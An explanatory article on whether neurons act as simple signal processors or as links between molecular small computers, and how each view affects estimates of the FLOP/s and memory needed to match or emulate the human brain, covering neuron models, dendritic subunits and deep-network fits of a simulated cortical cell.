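# Neurons as information processors or as links between small computers, and what each account implies for estimates of brain computation

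## The neuron and two accounts of what it does

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, with between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion points of contact, and their joint activity underlies perception, movement, memory and thought. Neuroscientists agree on much about how one neuron signals to another, but much less about how much of the brain's computing takes place inside each cell and which physical change preserves a memory for years.

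In the processor view, a neuron computes by converting incoming signals into outgoing electrical pulses, and long-term memory is stored mainly in the strengths of the contacts between cells. In the small-computer view, molecules inside each cell do much of the computing and storing, and the pulses carry messages between cells. A neuron has thousands of contacts with its neighbours but many millions of molecules, so the choice of view affects any estimate of the computing power and memory a machine would need to do what a brain does.

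### How a neuron sends a signal

A neuron's main body, the soma, contains the nucleus and its DNA. Dendrites branch off from the soma and receive most of the incoming signals. The axon, a long thin projection, carries signals away and splits at its end into terminals, which meet other cells at synapses. At a typical synapse, a narrow gap separates the axon terminal of the sending cell from a dendrite of the receiving cell.

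Signalling depends on electric charge. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on the two sides, which produces a voltage across the membrane. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they open. If the voltage reaches a threshold, voltage-sensitive channels open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it opens channels that admit calcium. The calcium can trigger the release of neurotransmitter molecules into the gap between the two cells. The chance that a spike causes release ranges from less than one in ten at some terminals to more than nine in ten at others. The molecules bind to receptors on the receiving cell and open ion channels there, which pushes that cell's voltage towards or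 away from its threshold. The expected size of the push from one spike is the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells, a process called synaptic plasticity.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gathered the counts that most estimates of brain computation need. The best count of neurons is 86.1 billion, give or take 8 billion, and each has on average 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. A neuron can fire more than a hundred times a second, but spikes cost energy and the average is far lower. One energy budget for the cortex allows about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives

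10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second ≈ 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

Many older estimates are higher because they assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. The figure leaves out other signalling between cells, such as neuropeptides and nitric oxide, which diffuse widely, and signals through direct electrical junctions between neighbouring neurons.

### From gene to protein

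Channels, receptors and pumps are proteins, and the instructions for making them are in the nucleus. To make a protein, the cell copies a gene, a stretch of DNA, into RNA, then edits the RNA and moves it out of the nucleus. Molecular machines translate the RNA's sequence into a chain of amino acids, which folds into the protein. Neurons do some of this translation in the dendrites, far from the soma.

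Nearly every cell in a body has the same genes, but different cell types use different ones. *Cellular computation and cognition* (Fitch, 2023) compares the genome to a library from which each type of cell reads different books. Transcription factors provide part of the control. They are proteins that attach to DNA near a gene and raise or lower the rate at which it is copied, and humans have roughly 1,600 kinds. Chemical marks control genes more slowly. DNA methylation, for example, attaches a small chemical group to a DNA base and can change how strongly a gene is expressed without changing its sequence. Some marks last as long as the cell, which can be decades for a neuron.

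Most proteins do not last nearly that long. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) gives half-lives of two to five days for most synaptic proteins. A lasting memory therefore has to outlive most of the molecules present when it formed, wherever the brain stores it. Synapses could still store memories, because a pattern can survive the replacement of its parts, but something must maintain the pattern.

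Proponents of both accounts agree that spikes and neurotransmitters alter a cell's chemistry, that the chemistry alters gene expression, and that gene expression alters how the cell responds to later spikes. They disagree about whether the chemistry mostly builds and maintains a signalling device, or itself stores and computes with the details of experience.

### Storing, moving and transforming information

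A physical system can store information, move it or transform it. A printed page stores information without transforming it, a cable moves a signal, ideally without changing it, and an adding circuit turns two numbers into a third, which it may lose a moment later. The brain needs all three abilities, and evidence for one of them inside the cell is weak evidence for the others. For example, a methyl group that stays on a gene for thirty years could store information without computing anything, while a burst of calcium can combine two signals and leave no trace an hour later.

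Engineers measure storage in bits or bytes, communication in bits per second, and transformation commonly in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A machine with plenty of FLOP/s can still have too little memory for a task. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store all the synaptic weights (about 10,000 terabytes) and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

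One can estimate brain computation in FLOP/s without assuming that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares this to a builder who wants to cross a river with a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge, made of steel. The builder can work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel without supposing that the old bridge contains any. That number would be enough, though a better design might need fewer. Similarly, one can represent a spike's arrival as adding a synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP, whatever the membrane is physically doing. Carlsmith also assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so a discovery about storage alone could leave the estimates almost unchanged.

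### The processor view

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, gave the processor view its barest mathematical form. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not. To fire it, a fixed number of its synapses must be active within a very short window, regardless of where they lie on the cell and of what the cell did before. Any active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, the only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse, and the wiring does not change. Counting time in synaptic delays, with E the number of active excitatory synapses, I the number of active inhibitory ones and θ the threshold, the rule is:

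the neuron fires at time t if and only if E(t − 1) > θ and I(t − 1) = 0.

A cell that follows this rule stores nothing from one moment to the next, and all the computing power comes from connecting cells into a network. A cell with two synapses and a suitable threshold fires only when both inputs are active, which is a logical AND. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such cells can implement a wide class of logical expressions, and that loops in the wiring let activity sustain itself and so retain some information about the past.

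McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons are more complicated. For example, a cell's threshold rises after it fires, so the cell carries some record of its own history. They showed that a cell with a fixed threshold can replace such a cell if one adds loops of extra neurons, of different lengths, that lead back to it and inhibit it for the right number of steps. They stressed that this equivalence was formal and did not explain what happens in a brain, where they attributed these effects to electrical and chemical changes. The proof still matters to the present dispute because a cell with internal memory and a cell without it but with extra wiring can produce the same outputs, so one cannot tell from behaviour alone where the memory is.

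Later models gave each synapse its own weight, wᵢ. The neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs, Σ wᵢxᵢ, exceeds a threshold, where xᵢ is 1 if a spike has just arrived at synapse i and 0 otherwise. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two cells strengthens when they fire together, and in 1973 Bliss and Lømo reported long-term potentiation, a persistent rise in synaptic response after intense stimulation. Together these supplied the memory that the 1943 neuron lacked. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, summarises the resulting textbook view that memories consist of associations between events and that the engram, the physical change that stores a memory, is a pattern of synaptic strengths.

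Few neuroscientists think that a neuron is literally a weighted sum. The processor view allows for elaborate dendrites and changes in a cell's excitability, as long as the cell's job is still to convert input into spikes and the lasting record stays mainly at synapses. Carlsmith gives an argument for looking at cells this way. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by affecting the signals that the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals may leave out or summarise the rest. This argument is sound, and someone who thinks neurons are links between small computers can accept it too. It limits what a model has to reproduce, but doesn't settle how much hidden state and internal computation the model needs to do that.

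### The small-computer view

The idea that cells compute owes much to the study of organisms with no neurons. Bray (1995), in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, observed that many proteins seem to exist mainly to transfer and process information, rather than to build structures or transform nutrients. Linked into circuits, these proteins can amplify a signal, integrate it over time or store it. In single-celled organisms, such circuits control behaviour in place of a nervous system. Bray (2009), in *Wetware*, extended the case to living cells in general. Neurons are cells, so they have this machinery too. The small-computer view makes the further claim that neurons use it for thinking or remembering, which does not follow from their having it.

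*Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) defines a memory mechanism as one that carries facts learned from experience forward in time in a form that later computation can use. Durations and distances are such facts. In the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account, as Gershman describes it, molecules inside the cell encode these quantities, spikes make them available to other neurons, and synaptic plasticity plays no part in storage.

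Fitch makes the broadest claim, that every cell contains a computer. Its parts are already known: gene regulation, protein signalling, the shape and electrical behaviour of the dendrites, and the pattern of connections. Electrical events take milliseconds, protein signalling is slower, and gene expression is the slowest, so over a few milliseconds one can treat the slower layers as fixed. Fitch estimates that a neuron's synaptic weights hold 1 to 10 kilobytes and argues that the rest of the cell could hold much more. He disagrees with Gallistel's suggestion that the brain writes memories into RNA or DNA sequences, because he knows of no mechanism for it. Fitch makes a strong case that neurons have this capacity, but a much weaker one that they use it. He concedes that nobody knows how far gene-expression patterns record the individual history of an adult neuron, or whether a mark that affects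 the whole cell could control particular connections.

*Sketch of a Novel Approach to a Neural Model* (Scheler, 2022) proposes that each neuron is a processor that runs its own program. Spikes pass horizontally through the network, while a vertical system inside each cell links the membrane to the signalling proteins beneath it and to the nucleus. The cell filters incoming signals, and many leave no trace. A revised version, *Sketch of a novel approach to a neural model* (2026), gives the example of cyclic AMP, a small molecule that relays signals inside cells. When the enzymes that break it down are scarce, cyclic AMP accumulates, and an incoming signal can reach the nucleus and trigger the production of new proteins. When the cell has little cyclic AMP, the same signal has little effect. Two neurons with identical inputs may therefore respond differently and store different memories. The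 proposal is still a position paper without a worked-out model. Of its two published reviewers, one approved it with reservations and the other did not approve it.

Another version of the link view treats parts of cells as the small computers. Fitch describes dendritic branches, called dendritic subunits, that each combine their own inputs and apply their own threshold before passing on a result, which makes one neuron resemble a small network. Other researchers place the chemical machinery at single synapses. This version multiplies the number of computing units per neuron. It also makes the link view less distinct from the processor view, since a synapse could hold far more than a weight.

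### Where the accounts differ

The metaphors concern two things that an experimenter could in principle measure. The first is where the brain keeps lasting state, meaning the physical feature that, if changed, would change a memory. The second is how much processing a cell does between receiving one message and sending the next.

| Position | Where lasting state is kept | Processing between messages |
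|---|---|---|
| Processor view | Mainly in synaptic weights | Conversion of synaptic input into spikes |
| Small-computer view | Largely in molecules inside the cell | Substantial chemical computation, which also shapes the reply |
| Small computers within a cell | In dendritic branches or in the chemistry of single synapses | Many local computations, which the cell then combines |
| Gershman's synthesis | Both in synapses and in molecules inside the cell | Fast inference by spiking networks, with a model of the world held inside cells |

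How much a neuron computes and how much it stores can vary independently. Neurons might have powerful dendrites but keep every memory in synaptic weights. The brain would then need more operations per second than a simple count suggests, but little extra storage. Or neurons might store facts in their DNA marks and rarely use them, which would add storage but very few operations. Both quantities are hard to measure. Carlsmith notes that no technique can record from, or stimulate, all of a neuron's synapses at once, so nobody has a complete table of inputs and outputs for even one cell in a living brain.

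Mixed positions are common. Gershman proposes that molecules inside the cell store a generative model, which describes how causes in the world produce sensations, while synapses store the parameters of an inference model, which works backwards from sensations to probable causes. He keeps a role for synaptic plasticity because it may consume around a tenth of the cortex's energy and because experiments link it causally to learned behaviour. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) defends synaptic storage against its critics but includes biochemical changes inside the cell as a second component of the theory. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) describes the synaptic model as dominant and the molecular one as a challenger whose mechanisms still need substantial validation.

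Part of the disagreement is about where the burden of proof lies. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. Because the data are so incomplete, an expert's conclusion depends largely on the starting point.

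### A cell that must remember an interval

Suppose an animal hears a tone and, a fixed fraction of a second later, feels a puff of air on its eye. After enough repetitions, its brain has recorded the interval, and the animal blinks shortly before the puff is due. The timing of the blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire steadily and inhibit the cells they connect to. After training, certain Purkinje cells pause when the tone sounds, and this pause allows the blink.

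On the standard synaptic account, the timing comes from cells other than the Purkinje cell. The tone sets off activity in granule cells, whose fibres make around 200,000 synapses on each Purkinje cell, and different granule cells are active at different moments. The puff arrives by a separate route, the climbing fibre, and weakens whichever granule-cell synapses were active just before it. When the tone next sounds and those granule cells become active, they excite the Purkinje cell less, and it pauses. The synaptic weights store the memory, but they can time the pause only in combination with the changing pattern of input. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (Majoral, Zemmar and Vicente, 2020) argues that if synaptic weights coded the interval, the timing of the pause should shift with the duration and frequency of the input.

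If the cell itself stores the interval, a brief signal should produce the whole pause at the learned time, and further input should make no difference. Gallistel and colleagues analysed recordings from ferrets whose forebrains had been disconnected, some of them trained by direct electrical stimulation of the granule-cell fibres. The trained intervals ran from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds. One volley of spikes was enough to trigger the pause, its timing scaled with the trained interval, and later volleys did not affect it. These results are hard to explain with the weights-only account of this cell, but an interval of under half a second in one unusual type of neuron is limited evidence for a theory of memory in general.

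Even if the interval is stored inside the cell, its exact location remains open. Majoral and colleagues model a calcium signal in the dendrite that acts as a clock, with chemical feedback that adjusts it after each pairing, perhaps separately at many synapses. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, place the record inside single synapses. A synapse could thus store the interval without storing it as a weight, so finding that a memory is "at the synapse" would not by itself show that the processor view is right. A cell that stores an interval also may not be able to report it well. In experiments with pairs of touches, *Representations of Subsecond Duration-Based Timing by Complex Spike Synchrony* (2026) found that individual Purkinje cells fired too rarely to signal the gap accurately, while synchronous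 firing across the population did track it.

### Matching a task and emulating a brain

How much the choice between these accounts matters depends on whether the goal is task-matching or emulation. Task-matching means performing the tasks a brain can perform, by any internal means. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a difficult software problem and producing working code within an hour. He sets aside consciousness and personal identity. Emulation means reproducing a particular brain's internal workings closely enough that its behaviour and memories carry over.

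To match the brain's performance on a timing task, any timer can replace the Purkinje cell, whether the animal stored the interval in synaptic weights, calcium stores or DNA. The equivalence that McCulloch and Pitts proved justifies this kind of substitution. The biology still counts as evidence, because Carlsmith's main method estimates how much computation would suffice to model the brain's own mechanisms. A more complex neuron raises that estimate, though the estimate may then exceed what the task requires.

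An emulation has to recover the interval that this animal learned. If the record lies in molecules inside the cell, even an exact map of every synapse will miss it. The people building the emulation would need to read those molecules and know how they encode the interval, but would not necessarily have to simulate their chemistry from moment to moment, because a value such as 0.3 seconds takes only a few bits to store. On the small-computer view, an emulation could therefore need much more measurement and memory but few additional operations per second. The operations rise as well only if the molecules are also transforming information between spikes.

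## Turning incoming signals into spikes

On the processor view, a model of a neuron only has to convert incoming spikes into outgoing ones. Published models use anywhere from about five FLOPs to nearly twenty million FLOPs per simulated millisecond, mostly because modelers disagree about how to treat the dendrites.

### Models without dendrites

The simplest models shrink the cell to a point. Artificial neural networks use a weighted sum passed through a nonlinearity:

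y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Here b is a constant that shifts the threshold, and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The inputs xᵢ and the output y usually stand for firing rates, not single spikes. The formula describes which patterns of input excite a cell and how strongly. It has no term for time, so its output is the same whether two spikes arrive together or 50 milliseconds apart.

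The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds time. Between spikes, the membrane voltage V obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

where I(t) is the current coming in through the synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, V_rest is the resting voltage and τ is the membrane time constant, often about 20 milliseconds. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. A push of 5 millivolts fades to about 1.8 millivolts after 20 milliseconds, so inputs that arrive close together can fire the cell when the same inputs spread out cannot. Carlsmith takes the price of such models from a comparison that Izhikevich published in 2004, which gives 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s for each cell.

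A basic integrate-and-fire cell has no history beyond its voltage. Real neurons often slow down under steady input, or fire in bursts. Izhikevich's own model, at the 13-FLOP end of the range, reproduces many of these habits with a second variable, u, which holds the cell back after it fires:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Once v passes threshold, the squared term makes it rise faster and faster, which produces the upstroke of the spike. When v reaches 30 millivolts, it drops to c and u rises by d. Changing a, b, c and d gives cells that fire regularly, in bursts or with growing pauses between spikes. None of these parameters corresponds to a particular ion channel, so the model cannot predict, for example, how a cell responds when a drug blocks its potassium channels.

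The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, does represent channels:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance. The last three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a leak. Each is a conductance g multiplied by the difference between the present voltage V and the voltage E at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation of the form dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m, where the opening rate α and the closing rate β depend on voltage. A small rise in voltage quickly opens the m gates, sodium flows in and the voltage rises further. The slower h gates then shut off the sodium while the n gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls again. Simulating this takes 120 FLOPs for every 0.1 milliseconds, or 1.2 million FLOP/s, roughly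 100 to 240 times as many as the integrate-and-fire family needs.

The extra arithmetic in more detailed neuron models represents more of the cell's mechanism, but does not always improve predictions. In one result that Carlsmith collected, an elaborated integrate-and-fire model predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. In tests on real cells in a dish, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. But in most such tests the experimenter injects current straight into the soma. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, says that integrate-and-fire models fit these recordings better than biophysical models do, but objects that the recordings do not show what dendrites do to synaptic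 input.

### Models with dendrites

A multi-compartment model cuts the cell into short segments and gives each one its own voltage and channels. For segment k,

C_k dV_k/dt = I_syn,k − I_ion,k + Σⱼ g_jk(Vⱼ − V_k)

The first two terms are the synaptic current into the segment and the current out through its ion channels. The sum is the current that flows in from neighbouring segments. The approach grew out of Wilfrid Rall's cable theory, which treats a dendrite as a leaky cable along which signals shrink and spread. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, give Rall's result for the voltage after a brief input:

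V(t) = c₀e^(−t/τ₀) + c₁e^(−t/τ₁) + c₂e^(−t/τ₂) + …

The longest time constant, τ₀, is the membrane time constant. The shorter ones describe how charge evens out along the branches, and the coefficients depend on where the input arrived. A point-neuron model keeps only the first term.

The computation required grows with the number of segments. A model with several hundred segments, each needing as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley cell, requires close to 10⁹ FLOP/s. De Schutter considers the traditional segment length, tens of micrometres, adequate for modelling voltage. Molecular events happen on much smaller scales, and modellers now also build three-dimensional meshes with a resolution of about 100 nanometres. More detail does not necessarily make a model more accurate, and without a complete record of a real neuron's inputs and outputs for comparison, nobody knows how accurate even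 the detailed models are.

### Dendritic subunits and NMDA spikes

Dendrites do more than deliver current to the soma, because some of their channels respond to the voltage around them. If dendrites only delivered current, a few correction terms would be enough to describe them. The most important voltage-sensitive channel in the cortex's dendrites is the NMDA receptor, which opens fully only when neurotransmitter has bound to it and the local voltage is already raised. One active synapse therefore makes its neighbours more effective. When enough synapses on the same stretch of dendrite are active together, their currents reinforce each other and produce an NMDA spike, in which that stretch jumps to a high voltage for tens of milliseconds. The same number of synapses scattered over the whole tree might not produce one.

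A stretch of dendrite that behaves like this is a dendritic subunit. In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel described the resulting cell as a two-layer network:

output = g( Σⱼ aⱼ · s( Σ wᵢxᵢ over the inputs on branch j ) )

Each branch applies the nonlinearity s to its own inputs, and the soma applies g to the weighted sum of the branches' outputs. Carlsmith reports that this formula explained 94% of the variance in the responses of a detailed simulated cell, compared with 82% for a single-layer formula. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) reviews a different model, the dendritic neuron model, in which each branch passes its inputs through a smooth threshold and multiplies the results, so it responds strongly only when all the results are high. The cell then adds up the branches' outputs.

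Estimates of the number of subunits are modest. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues review, a human pyramidal cell from cortical layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, and the equivalent rat cell could produce 14. Several experts whom Carlsmith consulted expected that a handful of subunits would be enough. One set of simulations, driven by input like that in a living brain, predicted a cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy using a single nonlinearity for the whole dendritic tree. In recordings from living rats, however, dendritic spikes occurred five to ten times as often as spikes at the soma. Spikes use energy, so such a high rate would be hard to explain if dendritic spikes did nothing.

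### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

A single weighted sum with a threshold θ cannot compute exclusive-or, the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The cell must stay silent without input, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so its input weights must satisfy w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the cell wrongly fires when both inputs are active. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation of single-layer networks famous in 1969.

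Gidon and colleagues (2020) stimulated the dendrites of cells in layers 2 and 3 in slices of human cortex and saw brief spikes carried by calcium, as described in Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*. Stronger stimulation made the response weaker. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, these calcium spikes are largest when the stimulus only just reaches threshold. A dendrite with this property can compute exclusive-or, because it can respond to either of two inputs alone and fail to respond to both together. The team demonstrated the full operation in a computer model built to match the recordings, but did not show a human neuron using it.

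The discovery matters more for what a cell can compute than for how much computation a model of the cell requires. Calculating a response that rises and then falls takes only an extra comparison or two. Poirazi, who helped build the model, pointed out that two ordinary dendrites can together compute exclusive-or, and wondered why the cell would need a more complicated way to do it within one dendrite.

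### Recordings in living animals

Tissue slices lack most of the input that a working brain provides, so the best evidence that subunits matter has to come from active animals. Two studies published in *Science* in 2026 provide such evidence.

Attila Losonczy's group imaged voltage in the dendrites and somas of pyramidal cells in CA3, part of the hippocampus, while mice explored virtual environments for rewards. These were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* reports that activity in the dendrites and soma generally matched in familiar surroundings. When the experimenters moved the reward, the soma adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of the earlier activity. In an entirely new environment, dendrites represented the new reward locations first and the soma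 caught up later, as The Transmitter's *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* also describes. Losonczy suggests that dendrites may act as local memory devices. The recordings show that one voltage cannot describe the whole cell, but they don't show whether the lingering dendritic activity stores the old location or only reflects input from other cells that still represent it.

The second study tested whether dendritic activity affects the cell's output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making*, studied mice that sorted sounds under a changing rule, which the animals had to infer. An earlier version, *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, reports that in certain output neurons of the auditory cortex, the soma mostly represented the sound, while the apical dendrite, the long branch that reaches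 towards the brain's surface, represented the rule. When the researchers used light to inhibit the dendrites, the soma's output no longer properly reflected the flexible categorisation. This is causal evidence that the cell combines two kinds of information from different compartments. A two-compartment model might be enough to reproduce this effect.

Dendrites may also be less independent in some cells than in others. In voltage imaging of CA1, the region next to CA3, in mice moving through virtual reality, two or three electrical compartments accounted for most of the voltage dynamics. Almost all fast spikes in those dendrites had travelled back from the soma, though they sometimes set off slower dendritic events that made the soma fire in bursts.

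### How much a branching cell adds to the cost

Carlsmith works through a cell with 1,000 inputs. Suppose an addition costs 1 FLOP and a nonlinearity costs 10, which is generous for the simplest kinds. A point neuron needs

1,000 (additions) + 10 (nonlinearity) = 1,010 FLOPs.

Now split the inputs among ten subunits of 100 inputs each, and let the soma combine the ten results:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs.

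With 11% more arithmetic, the cell can now do things that no point neuron can. Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs, 10 for its nonlinearity and one for adding its result at the soma.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the research funder Open Philanthropy, suggested that the tree structure of dendrites keeps the increase small in general. Each input joins the tree at one place, and each branch passes its result down a single path towards the soma, so the useful number of subunits cannot exceed the number of inputs. Even with a subunit for every input, the total is 1,010 + 11 × 1,000 = 12,010 FLOPs, about twelve times the point neuron's. A layer of an artificial network has no such limit, because every unit can receive every input. A thousand units with a thousand inputs each would together require a million additions.

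Several experts found this argument persuasive, but Shaul Druckmann doubted that one could treat the compute dendrites require so simply. The argument assumes that each nonlinearity takes little compute and that signals flow mainly one way. Spikes that travel back into the dendrites violate the second assumption, though they still have to follow the branches.

A larger difficulty is how often the model computes. The figure of 1,010 FLOPs is for a model that processes every input at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Estimates of brain computation usually count operations only for spikes that do arrive, which gives a much lower total. If 1,000 inputs each deliver one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. A point neuron that uses 1 FLOP for each arrival and 10 FLOPs per millisecond for its own nonlinearity needs 11,000 FLOP/s. If the model also updates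 100 subunits every millisecond at 11 FLOPs each, it needs another 1.1 million FLOP/s. The dendrites then increase the computation by a factor of about a hundred, despite their tree shape.

A program might avoid much of this work by updating a subunit only when a spike arrives. Each of those 100 subunits has ten inputs and receives about ten spikes per second in total, so no spike arrives in about 99% of milliseconds. If the subunit's voltage simply decays between spikes, the program can calculate the decay in one step when the next spike arrives. But an NMDA spike lasts tens of milliseconds and would need several updates after each arrival. The amount of computation needed to model dendrites therefore depends on how much of a subunit's behaviour between inputs a model can summarise, which cannot be determined from the counting argument.

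### Predicting a simulated cell with a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, took the opposite approach to estimating a neuron's computation. They started with the most detailed model of a cell they could get and searched for an artificial network that would reproduce its output.

Their target was a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with a reconstructed dendritic tree and a dozen types of ion channel. Each of its 639 dendritic segments had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. They drove these inputs with random spike trains whose rates varied over time, and recorded the voltage and spikes at the soma. The network's task was to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the incoming spikes.

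The researchers first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit was enough, and its learned weights recovered the exponential decay built into the neuron. Fully connected networks failed on the layer 5 cell. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. This type of network slides learned filters along the recent history of its input.

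The AUC measures spike prediction as the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911 and explained 94.6% of the variance in the somatic voltage. That is very good, but spikes are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. False alarms in 0.2% of milliseconds would add two false spikes per second, which is as many as some cortical cells fire.

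Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA conductances from the simulated cell, leaving its branches and other channels in place. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched this cell equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913, so most of the difficulty of matching the original cell had come from its NMDA receptors. Without them, the network also gave almost no weight to synapses on the far apical branches, which suggests that those synapses need NMDA currents to influence the soma. Four hidden units were enough to match a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, and one of these units responded best when the synapses fired in order from the tip towards the soma.

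Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. Its filters span 35 time steps, so for each millisecond it performs

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-accumulates in the first layer

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million in the other six.

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, or two FLOPs. The total for a single cell is about 9 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond, which is close to 10¹⁰ per second, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. This is more than a million times the computation an integrate-and-fire neuron requires.

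The network nevertheless ran several orders of magnitude faster than the original simulation, probably mostly because it ran on parallel hardware. Simulating 639 segments with the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, and extra channels and finer time steps might raise this ten- or twentyfold, to about what the network uses. If so, the network saves little arithmetic over the simulation.

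### Predicting a cell and doing what the predictor can do

Beniaguev and colleagues describe a cortical neuron as a deep processing unit, but it may not be as powerful as a seven-layer network. They proposed testing this by teaching a real layer 5 cell to do something such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence of great computing power. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a single neuron could manage it.

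The fit alone does not support the conclusion. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot run the supercomputer's other programs. A network of a given size can compute a very large number of functions, depending on its weights, and the neuron has to match only one of them. A network built from straight-line pieces, for instance, needs many units to accurately trace the smooth wave produced by a device that can do nothing else. As the paper describes the cell, learning changes only the synapses, which correspond to the network's input layer. The deeper layers represent fixed properties of the cell, so the neuron could never learn most of what the network can.

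Sometimes a complicated cell implements a simple operation. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, whose dendrites and soma appear to use intricate biophysics to calculate logarithms, sums and products. A computer could perform these operations directly, which would take less computation than simulating the biophysics and would be enough to match the neuron's performance on the task.

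The size of the network also depends on its design. The paper describes its result as an upper bound, since it tested only two kinds of network and a smaller one might exist. The data were released so that others could look for one.

### Smaller networks for the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. A convolutional network carries nothing forward from one millisecond to the next, so it must work out the cell's present condition afresh from the recent input. A real membrane keeps its voltage. Spieler and colleagues gave their model a small set of memory units, m, that persist and fade:

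m_t = κ·m_(t−1) + λ(1 − κ)·Δm_t, with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Δt is the time step, τ is the unit's own time constant and λ scales the updates. A small network with one hidden layer calculates the change Δm_t from the current synaptic input and the previous memory. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses in 45 virtual branches and passes only the branch totals to the hidden layer.

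Both versions passed the AUC of 0.991 that counted as a good fit. Each weight takes part in about one multiply-accumulate per millisecond, so doubling the number of parameters and multiplying by 1,000 gives an approximate cost in FLOP/s:

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | Approximate FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
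| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1 × 10⁷ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10⁶ |

The estimated computation needed to predict the same simulated cell to the same standard has fallen by a factor of more than a thousand, and it could fall further. In the smallest model, summation within a branch is linear and all synaptic inputs fade at the same rate, so a program could keep one running total per branch and update it only when a spike arrives. That would leave about 2,300 multiply-accumulates per millisecond, or 5 × 10⁶ FLOP/s, which is only about four times what a Hodgkin-Huxley cell needs.

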